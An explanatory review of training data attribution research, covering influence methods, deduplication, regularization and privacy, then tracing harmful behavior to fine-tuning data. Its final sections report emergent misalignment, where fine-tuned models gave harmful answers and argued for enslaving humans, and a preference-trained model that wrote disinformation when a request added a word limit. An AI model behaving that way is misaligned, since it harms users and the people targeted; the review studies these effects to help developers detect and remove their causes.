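Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that a small model is often a good guide to a large one, even though influence changes so much with size. They trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. Across the datasets, the losses of models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of models with 760 million, even though the small models used 175 times less compute. Even on some tests where the small models answered no better than chance, their losses showed which datasets would help the larger model.

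The agreement weakened for the smallest models (40 million parameters) on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. It also varied between individual questions, and was weaker on SQuAD than on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

These results are compatible with those of Grosse and colleagues. Khaddaj and colleagues changed whole datasets, for example by training on Wikipedia instead of another source, and two models can agree about which dataset is better while relying on different documents within it. They tested the attribution of individual examples only in image classifiers. On ImageNet, attribution scores from networks 1,000 times smaller predicted the large network's behavior almost as well as its own scores did, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.19 and 0.21 respectively. Both values are low, so this mostly shows that small and large networks are about equally poor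 at attributing behavior to individual examples. A developer can reasonably use small models to choose between data sources, but the case for using them to trace a large model's answer to a particular document is much weaker.

### Influential passages and passages that state a fact

Facts offer a clearer test of what influence methods find, because an investigator can check whether a passage states the answer. In the study by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, influential passages and passages that stated the fact overlapped more in larger models, but the two sets still differed.

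Results from larger models are similar. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) summarizes *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2025), which applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. The study's main claim, stated in its title, is that models reason by drawing on procedural knowledge, or knowledge of how to do something. If so, a document showing how to solve one equation could influence a model's answer to another without containing that answer, so a search for the answer would miss the document.

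A low rate of passages that state the fact is hard to interpret on its own, because the method may have failed or the model may have learned the fact from less direct evidence.

### A controlled test of influence functions

Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment to reduce this ambiguity. They chose four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, and for each one they

1. split the training text into sentences with the pattern or fact and sentences without it,
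2. trained one model on everything and another only on the sentences without it,
3. kept the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and
4. checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question came from the removed set.

The researchers trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They ranked sentences by their influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself," minus their influence on a nearly identical wrong version, such as "The boy hurt herself." The subtraction removes influence unrelated to the grammar.

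The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that contained the target pattern, for the model with the most training data. GradSim compares gradients directly, TrackStar is the method from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, and K-FAC is a slightly simpler form of EK-FAC.

| Pattern | Example | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | 77% | 78% | 86% |
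| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Questions with "which" or similar | Which girls ran? | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns, though a standard text search matched it on reflexive pronouns and questions. For reflexive pronouns, text search found the target every time because the correct and wrong sentences differ only in the pronoun. It did worse than K-FAC on the other two patterns. The percentages for "there" and for words that need a negative come from only 69 and 33 test questions, respectively.

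Many of the sentences that counted as misses were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it links a boy with a masculine word. For reflexive pronouns, the share of exact matches was higher in models with less training data, which suggests that models with more data relied more on such related evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues report that *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a parallel study by Dai and colleagues (2026), removed influential sentences that lacked the target pattern. This reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences, so at least some of the apparent misses had contributed to accuracy.

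Facts were harder to trace, and no method exceeded 35%. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. The experiment also isolated facts less cleanly than grammar. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on the facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so the models could often answer without those sentences.

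The test has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once, although influence estimates vary between runs. They scored only a sample of the training text, and they scaled all gradients to the same length, which may favor short fragments. They did not examine whether a sentence's influence depends on when it appeared in training. The subtraction also works only if the investigator knows a wrong alternative. Without the subtraction, the methods did much worse on reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative, so when tracing a real output, it helps to compare it with a plausible alternative where possible.

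### Whether influence spreads over more documents

Measurements only partly support the idea that influence spreads over more documents as models and datasets grow. In the models that Grosse and colleagues studied, influence is concentrated in a small share of sequences and roughly follows a power law, but a power law at one size does not show how the spread changes with size. Nishida and colleagues found smaller differences between kinds of text in larger models, but they measured parameter movement, and different learning rates may explain part of the change.

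The answer also depends on whether one counts influential documents or measures their share of the dataset. Suppose the r-th most influential document always has influence proportional to 1/r. In a dataset of a million documents, about 750 of them (0.075%) account for half of the total influence. In a dataset of 100 million, about 7,500 (0.0075%) do. An investigator would then need to find ten times as many influential documents in a dataset a hundred times larger.

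The claim that influence spreads across more documents as the training data grows is mainly an inference from how training works. When a model can learn the same thing from more documents, each one becomes less necessary. This should apply to grammar, common knowledge and widely discussed themes. It should not apply to the ferry time on the Skerrow page, because unrelated documents don't give the model another source for it. Adding them might stop the model from reproducing the time, but as long as it still can, the page remains the cause.

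Increasing model size could either spread influence across more documents or concentrate it in fewer. Larger models seem to draw on more abstract similarities, so more documents can affect any one answer, but they also learn more from a single exposure, which could give a rare document more influence. Researchers could test this directly by training models of several sizes on nested datasets, tracing the same behavior in each, and counting how many of the top-ranked documents they have to remove before the behavior changes.

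## What deduplication and regularization do to traceability

Before training, developers usually remove most duplicate text. They also use regularization methods, which discourage a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Both can reduce verbatim recall, but they often affect membership evidence and influence differently.

### How deduplication works

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduced two widely used deduplication tools. One removes all but one copy of any repeated passage of 50 tokens or more. It builds a suffix array, which lists every position in the dataset, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Identical passages end up next to each other, so one pass through the list finds them all.

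The other tool removes near-duplicates, such as a news story that two sites publish under different headlines. It treats each document as a set of five-token sequences and measures the overlap s, the number of sequences two documents share divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing every pair would take too long, so the tool compares short random fingerprints instead. A pair becomes a candidate with probability

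1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

which is over 99% for an overlap of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and less than 2% for 0.6. A slower word-by-word comparison then confirms or rejects each candidate.

Lee and colleagues ran two tools for finding duplicate text on C4, a large web-page dataset whose creators had already removed repeated paragraphs. About 3% of the pages were still near-duplicates of others, and 7% of the tokens belonged to repeated passages. One sentence about wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times.

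### The early experiments

To measure the effect on recall, Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4 and generated 100,000 unprompted samples from each model. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
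| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of about 6 to 14. It did not noticeably harm predictions on validation pages without near-duplicates in the training data, but the models did worse on pages with them.

Deduplication can widen the measured generalization gap even as the model memorizes less, because near-duplicates of validation text in the training set can lower the validation loss. Almost 5% of C4's validation pages had such a near-duplicate. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with an existing model, Transformer-XL, whose loss was 0.08 nats lower on its official validation set than on the part of that set without near-duplicates in training. The same effect may explain why deduplicating C4 raised the loss on ordinary C4 validation text in *Scaling Data-Constrained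 Language Models* (2023). The best number of epochs in that paper was 59 with or without deduplication.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generated a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. At that rate, doubling a passage's copies would make the model generate it about eight times as often, whereas doubling the number of epochs only tripled the rate of generation. One possible reason is that an extra epoch repeats every passage, so no passage gains an advantage over the rest. But the duplicates occurred naturally, and passages that people copy often may also be easier to learn.

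Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each of two models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1.43 million different 400-character passages from its training data, while the one trained on C4 with repeated passages removed reproduced 68,000.

Deduplication weakened membership evidence less. The researchers tested whether attacks could distinguish copied passages from new ones in the models' generated text. Deduplication lowered the AUC of the zlib attack from 0.76 to 0.67, but the AUC of an attack that used a reference model barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.87. The comparison is imperfect because the copied passages differed between the two models. In a separate test, the AUC was close to 0.5 for passages with only one copy, but the reference attack identified 10% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

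### Near-duplicates that filters miss

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* retested the same models, confirmed that deduplication reduces memorization, and suggested that the filters had missed some duplicates. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such missed duplicates matter. They inserted artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of them into the training data of four models with about one to three billion parameters. They ran a membership attack on the original passage and compared its AUC after inserting altered copies with its AUC after inserting exact copies. From this they calculated the value of an altered copy as a fraction of an exact one.

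| Altered copy | Value, as a fraction of an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Paraphrases contributed little, and those that shared more wording with the original contributed more. The models seem to have combined fragments of matching text more than statements with the same meaning. Extraction tests gave similar results to the membership attack.

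Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose creators had removed near-duplicate documents. They chose passages with about 1,000 exact copies and estimated that each also had about 4,000 altered copies within 14 token edits. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French towns that differ only in the name and a few details. Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 copies within 20 edits. If each had 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy and these effects added up, together they would have the effect of 750 exact copies. These passages were duplicated unusually often, so the figures do not describe typical text.

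Copies left after deduplication may also do more harm as models grow. In the experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues, the most damaging number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for a 34-million-parameter model to about 155 for a 344-million-parameter one.

### How copies split causal credit

As with the poem on the Skerrow page, many copies can cause a recital together while no single copy matters. A small ridge regression, which fits data while penalizing large parameters, shows why. Suppose k identical records all have a target of 1, and a model with one parameter w minimizes

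k(w − 1)² + Lw²

where L sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = k/(k + L). With no records, w is 0.

| | L = 1 | L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from one record | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| Change after removing that record | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| Estimate from ten records | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| Change after removing one of the ten | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Change after removing all ten | 0.909 | 0.990 |

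With L = 1, ten copies bring the estimate much closer to the target than one does, but the effect of removing a single record falls from 0.5 to 0.009. An investigator who removed the records one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered. Weaker regularization widens the gap between the two cases. With L = 0.1, a lone record has more influence because the parameter is less restrained, while one of ten has less because the other nine already bring the estimate close to the target.

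Deduplication therefore makes causal attribution easier, even though it weakens recall. If the developer had kept only one of the ten records, removing that record would show its full effect.

### Removing groups and sharing credit

The direct solution is to remove all the copies together and retrain. Adding up the effects of removing each copy separately does not work, because with L = 1 the ten effects sum to 0.09, a tenth of the true total. The investigator must also decide which documents belong in the group. Deduplication tools can suggest a group, but the value of an altered copy falls gradually as it diverges from the original, so any cutoff is partly arbitrary.

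Group removal measures only the combined effect of the copies. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides that effect among them by averaging each record's contribution over every possible order of adding the records. With L = 1, the first record added raises the estimate by 0.5, the second by 0.167 and the tenth by 0.009. Each record is equally likely to be added at any position, so each receives a tenth of the total 0.909, or 0.091.

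The result depends on whether records or websites count as contributors. Suppose one website published nine of the records and another published one. Dividing credit by record gives the first site 90%. Dividing it by site gives the first site 72%, because in one of the two possible orders the other site's record comes first and contributes 0.5. The two answers are equally correct as descriptions of what training did, but dividing by record gives a site more credit for publishing extra copies.

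When the documents differ, an exact calculation requires training on every possible subset, which takes 1,024 runs for ten documents and over a million for twenty. Researchers can sample some of the orders instead, but each order still requires many runs. A Shapley share also doesn't predict the effect of removing a document. Each of the ten identical records has a share of 0.091, but deleting one would change the estimate by only 0.009.

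### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every parameter toward zero, much as the ridge penalty pulls w. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with different amounts of weight decay. In one-billion-parameter models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the generalization gap shrank steadily as weight decay increased. Validation loss was lowest at a weight decay of 0.6, well above the usual 0.1.

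In a longer run, with 140 tokens per parameter, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased validation loss from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model performed better after fine-tuning. A developer might therefore, for reasons unrelated to privacy, choose a setting that narrows the generalization gap. Han and colleagues did not test recall or membership.

Other evidence on recall is indirect. Eichin and colleagues found that weight decay counteracted memorization more for passages with many copies than for those with few. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that neither weight decay nor dropout is enough to prevent memorization in large language models.

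Experiments on membership found almost no effect at ordinary settings. In *ImpMIA* (2025), an attack on an image classifier had an AUC of 0.81 with or without weight decay. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reports the same for language models. The study fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows results on news articles, with the AUC of the best attack that used the original model as a reference. (The study labels its loss column as perplexity, but some values are below 1, which is impossible for perplexity, so they are probably losses in nats.)

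| Method | Validation loss | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with 5% dropout | 1.098 | 0.059 | 0.765 |
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 1.098 | 0.059 | 0.766 |
| 85% dropout | 1.096 | 0.033 | 0.686 |
| 95% dropout | 1.098 | 0.014 | 0.610 |
| 99% dropout | 1.108 | −0.003 | 0.553 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 1.223 | −0.011 | 0.539 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 1.256 | −0.015 | 0.527 |

Weight decay probably had no effect because it was too weak. At the study's learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks the parameters by one part in 100,000 per step, or less than 10% over 10,000 steps. It could still have an effect in pretraining, where runs are longer and learning rates are often higher.

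### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so its output cannot depend on any one of them. In the LoRA experiment, 95% dropout removed most of the attack's advantage without raising validation loss. That rate is extreme, but it applied only to the added parameters and left the original model intact. The study did not measure recall.

The gap can mislead, as results on a set of chatbot conversations show. With 85% dropout the gap was −0.007, which suggests no overfitting, yet the attack had an AUC of 0.663. The training conversations were probably harder to predict than the validation ones even before training. Models trained with differential privacy, which learn little about individual examples, had gaps of −0.034 to −0.054 on the same data. Relative to that baseline, the dropout model had still improved noticeably on its training text.

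### Early stopping

Stopping training early limits how often the model sees each example and how far its parameters can move. Kandpal and colleagues found that earlier checkpoints of a 117-million-parameter model reproduced less training text at nearly every level of duplication, but they still reproduced heavily duplicated passages far more often than other passages. Stopping early should also make membership harder to detect, since the AUC in experiments by Hayes and colleagues rose with each of the first few epochs. But as in the mean-estimation example, it can shrink the generalization gap tenfold without hiding any example from a well-informed investigator.

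*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found early stopping to be a weak defense for an image classifier. The model still reached 99.97% accuracy on its training images, compared with 87.93% on new ones. Regularization combined with 25% dropout gave 91.78% accuracy on new images and limited the membership inference attack's AUC to 0.56. Raising dropout to 50% lowered the AUC to 0.54, but accuracy on new images fell to 84.89%.

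In a language model, the generalization gap is already widening when validation loss reaches its lowest point, so stopping earlier to protect privacy produces a worse model.

### Losses that skip tokens

Hans and colleagues introduced the "goldfish" loss, which leaves a fixed selection of tokens out of the training loss. The model still reads these tokens as context for later ones, but it never learns to predict them from that passage. When it generates the passage, it has to guess each skipped token based on what it learned from other text, and one wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the original.

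Suppose a model gives each memorized token a probability of 0.999. It will reproduce all 256 tokens of a passage 77% of the time. If the training loss skips every third token and the model gives each skipped token a probability of 0.95, the chance of reproducing the whole passage falls to about 1%.

The same tokens have to be skipped in every copy of a passage, or the model would eventually learn all of them. Hans and colleagues therefore decide whether to skip a token by applying a fixed formula to the 13 tokens before it. This should work less well for near-duplicates. If 10% of a copy's tokens are replaced at random, about three quarters of its 13-token windows will contain a change, and the formula may give a different result for the token after each of those windows. The model may then learn a token from one copy even though it was skipped in another.

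In a test designed to force memorization, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them with the standard loss and none with the goldfish loss, which skipped a quarter of the tokens. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found a similar contrast in an 8-billion-parameter model after 128 exposures to each text. On a score where 1 is a perfect match, the standard model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish model stayed below 0.4. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested the goldfish loss on a 405-billion-parameter model, which recalled its training text exactly only about as often as text it had not seen in the experiment. Exact recall rose slightly during training, perhaps because the model had already learned the skipped tokens in pretraining.

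Skipping tokens left benchmark scores about the same, but validation loss fell more slowly because the model learned from fewer tokens. A model that skips a quarter of its tokens needs about a third more text to catch up. Measurements of the generalization gap under this loss are hard to find. Hans and colleagues report that membership attacks still work, with only slightly lower accuracy. This is expected because the model still trains on three quarters of the tokens, and its loss on those tokens can reveal that they were in its training data.

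### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes O,

Pr[M(D) in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in O] + δ

Developers usually achieve this by shortening any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length and then adding random noise to the sum. The definition also limits every membership test, because "the test flags this example" is one of the possible outcomes:

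true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × (false-positive rate) + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 2 and a tiny δ, a test with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 7.4% of members of the training set. In ordinary training, the test by Banaei and colleagues caught only 3.8% of documents that the model had seen once. The guaranteed limit can therefore be higher than the detection rate for typical documents without differential privacy, but it also covers the most exposed example and the best possible attack.

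*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model pretrained with differential privacy at ε = 2. When prompted with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, the model never produced the next 50, even allowing for small errors. Earlier Gemma models trained without differential privacy all showed some memorization. The batch size and number of steps imply about 53 trillion tokens of training on a dataset of 13 trillion, or roughly four passes, and the privacy guarantee covers all of them. The report includes no membership inference attack and does not give the generalization gap.

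VaultGemma scored well below Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size that Google trained with a newer recipe and without differential privacy. It scored 68% against 77% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, and 11% against 40% on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. Feldman's theory would predict this pattern, since many facts appear in only a few documents and a private model cannot learn much from any one of them. The two models also differ in other ways, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

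In the LoRA experiment, differential privacy made attacks little better than guessing, but it raised validation loss more than dropout did and made training 7 to 31 times slower. Setting ε to 10 worked almost as well as setting it to 1, although a value of 10 formally guarantees almost no privacy. Evidently, noise too weak to guarantee protection against stronger attacks can still defeat existing ones.

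VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each 1,024-token sequence separately, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. If a sequence has k identical copies, ε grows to k × ε. At a 1% false-positive rate, two copies raise the limit on the true-positive rate from 7.4% to about 55%, and with three copies the guarantee no longer limits it. A developer who wants the guarantee to protect documents also has to remove duplicates.

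### When privacy protection removes evidence

Some of these methods weaken the causal link between a document and the model, while others mainly hide it. Differential privacy weakens it by limiting how much any single sequence can change the model, so an investigator who finds no influential sequence has not missed one. This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of sequences grows, so a large collection can still have a strong combined effect, and a test of a publisher's whole archive may still work.

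The goldfish loss mainly hides the link between a model and a training document. The model still learns from the document but no longer recites it, and recitation is the evidence a publisher can most easily collect and explain to a court. Without it, the publisher would have to rely on membership tests, which usually require access to the model's token probabilities and a good reference model.

Deduplication can also remove evidence that a publisher planted deliberately. Some researchers propose adding "copyright traps" to websites. These are unique passages repeated many times so that a model trained on the site shows a detectable trace. A standard filter would delete the repeats. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) tested traps that vary slightly from copy to copy. Ten exact copies of a 100-token trap gave an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Replacing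 four evenly spaced tokens in each altered copy lowered the AUC only to 0.86. The longest passage that any two of these copies shared averaged 41 tokens, short enough to escape a typical 50-token filter.

Deduplication can also change which source appears responsible. If a filter keeps a blog's copy of an article and deletes the newspaper's original, the model learns the newspaper's text from a final training set that doesn't include the newspaper's page. Lee and colleagues warn that a filter may remove credits and attributions, because they often repeat across documents, and leave the content they describe.

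Developers can avoid much of this conflict by recording which documents were in each duplicate group, including the ones they deleted. An investigator could then identify every known source of a passage and retrain the model without that group. The records would not make the model more likely to reveal its training data, but the developer would have to protect the records themselves.

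## Tracing harmful behavior to fine-tuning data

Harmful behavior is easier to trace to fine-tuning data than to pretraining data. The developer has a list of every fine-tuning example, often only a few thousand, and a copy of the model from before fine-tuning began. Developers often make several passes over the data, which should strengthen each example's effect on the model. Fine-tuning also takes little enough compute that researchers can remove the suspected examples, train again and see whether the behavior changes. Defining the behavior to trace is harder, because a harmful tendency can appear in thousands of differently worded answers.

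### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks with insecure code as the answers. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code and sometimes argued for enslaving humans, but a model they fine-tuned on secure code did not. Broad harmful behavior that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report that 20% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected after the fact for interesting behavior, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

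The insecure code alone did not cause the behavior. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) notes that models did not become misaligned when the prompts explained that the code was for educational purposes. An investigator therefore has to consider the request and the answer together. Searching the training data for text about enslaving humans would not help, because nothing in the data resembles the harmful answers.

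The effect also depends on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but insecure code consistently misaligned only two of the 12 open models they tested, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12, although some test questions were about safety and harm, which are close to the subject of that training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the behavior was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, so an attribution result for one dataset may not hold for a slightly edited version.

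### Turning a behavior into an attribution target

An investigator can apply the influence formula to a behavior instead of a single output by replacing the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of a quantity φ that measures the behavior. Any such φ works if it changes smoothly with the model's parameters.

One choice for φ is the total loss over many answers that show the behavior, but these answers also share harmless features, such as being in English and giving advice. Paulo and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another model score how well aligned each answer was. They weighted each answer's gradient by its score minus the average score for that question. If a question had only two answers, with scores of 8 and 2, their weights would be 3 and −3, and the effect of the features they share would largely cancel out.

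Another choice is a direction in the model's activations, which are the numbers that a layer computes as the model processes text. Researchers can find a direction by averaging the activations for answers that show a trait and subtracting the average for answers that don't. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that uses activations to distinguish the two kinds of answer. Or they can use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, some of which people can interpret. Each method gives a vector v, and the dot product v·a measures how strongly the activations a express the trait.

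*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) showed that such directions can control behavior. Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 62% of the time when a feature associated with a harmful persona was added to its activations, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

However, training on a document that activates a harmful feature may not cause the harmful behavior. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Strong activation is therefore only a reason to suspect a document until someone tests its effect by retraining the model.

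### Concept Influence

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a training example affects a trait instead of the probability of particular words. It does this by setting φ in the influence formula to v·a, where v is the activation direction for the trait and a is the model's activation on a test answer. For one violent answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, ordinary influence functions picked out training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence picked out examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

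They also derived two faster methods by replacing the curvature matrix with the identity and ignoring how parameter changes affect the activations. The first, projection difference, scores a training example as

v·a(training answer) − v·a(model's own answer)

The second, the vector filter, keeps only the first term. This saves the time of generating the model's own answers, but it can give a high score to an example that resembles what the model already does, so training on it would change the model little. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to approximate the inverse curvature.

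Both faster methods use the model from before fine-tuning, so a developer can check the data before training on it. Using this earlier model may reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. In a test with GPT-2, *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that its attribution scores predicted the results of retraining slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model. But both sets of scores predicted the results poorly, with a linear datamodeling score of only 0.16 for the fine-tuned model.

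Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B for one epoch on four datasets: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and math solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was bad and half was benign. They ranked the examples with Concept Influence, ordinary influence functions and the two faster methods. They then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples and retrained the models. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

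Concept Influence did best at changing the evil score in Qwen on all four datasets. The faster methods did well on opinions and medical advice, which are closer to the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the math mistakes. But projection difference did best for sycophancy in Qwen on two of the datasets, and the vector filter often worked well in Llama.

Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of the data could make a model much more evil than training on all of it. With insecure code, the model's evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples. This is partly because half of the full dataset was benign, and the selection left out most of that half. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether some bad examples do more damage than others.

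The researchers also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained only on the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest, the benchmark score was still 67 and the evil score was 0.8. The vector filter did better here than either of the influence methods, which take more compute, although the harm was small even without filtering.

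### Which bad advice does the most damage

Paulo and colleagues tested whether bad examples differ in their effects, using datasets made up entirely of bad advice about careers, cars or education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B for one epoch on 5,900 examples from each dataset and tested it on the 44 questions, most of them about other subjects. The table shows results for career advice after they removed 20% of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each filter. WildGuard is a model that classifies requests and answers as safe or harmful.

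| Examples removed | Misaligned answers, approximate |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

Removing the most influential examples had only a modest effect, probably because the other 4,720 examples were also bad advice and could make up for the loss, much as duplicate records do. The differences were larger when the researchers divided the data into ten equal groups by estimated influence and trained a model on each. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the most influential group raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points and the least influential group lowered it by about 20.

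Even a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. A small subset can therefore cause more misalignment than the whole without containing unusually harmful examples, which may explain part of the Concept Influence result. Such a subset can also be enough to cause the behavior without being necessary, since many other subsets would cause it too.

Some of the difference between groups comes from how effectively they train a model to give bad advice. A model trained on the full career dataset gave bad career advice about 95% of the time, compared with just under 80% for one trained on the least influential 20% of the examples.

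The most influential examples were not always the ones that looked most harmful. In a mixture of good and bad career advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998), while EK-FAC influence scores did so less accurately (AUC 0.917). Yet removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful.

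The researchers could not find a property that explained the rankings and that a person could see by reading the examples. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate, and selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. An example's length and loss also did little to explain its ranking. One of the most influential answers told a landscaper who wanted to become an interior designer to avoid courses and watch home renovation shows. One of the least influential recommended a beginner's course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience.

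The rankings also differed between models. On the car advice, most pairs of models had a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.6, but on the other two datasets some correlations were negative. Rankings from two fine-tuning runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance explains only part of the disagreement between models. Filtering OLMo's training data by another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than filtering by OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families. An investigator should therefore compute influence on the model that misbehaved, and a developer can't assume that a list of dangerous examples for one model will apply to another.

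### A harmful behavior from preference training

These experiments used deliberately bad datasets. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, instead traced a behavior that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B. Before preference training, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterward, it still refused the plain request but complied in 95% of attempts when the user added "no more than 50 words".

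The researchers found 150 prompts on which only the combination of preference training and such a formatting instruction produced a harmful answer. They ran the answers from before and after preference training through the earlier model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction for the behavior. Each preference pair also has a direction, from the rejected answer to the accepted one. The researchers ranked all 378,000 pairs by how closely their directions matched the behavior's direction. In many of the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

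They then changed the data, repeated the preference training and measured how often the model gave harmful answers to 120 similar prompts from real users.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with answers from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

The first result is the best evidence that these pairs contributed to the behavior, because the researchers removed only 8% of the data. Swapping the answers also trains the model to refuse, so the extra reduction doesn't show that the original pairs caused 78% of the behavior. Removing four source models probably removed far more data. If all 20 source models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would have included an answer from at least one of the four. The researchers tried four ways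 of choosing which models to remove, and the 84% comes from the most successful one.

With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe beat both a gradient-based method and a language model that judged toxicity, but both did better than the probe for the smallest change tested. Running the probe on the full dataset cost about $30, excluding the cost of building it, compared with $320 and $500 for the other two methods. Filtering did not noticeably hurt math or instruction following, but it slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. Swapping also slightly reduced math performance.

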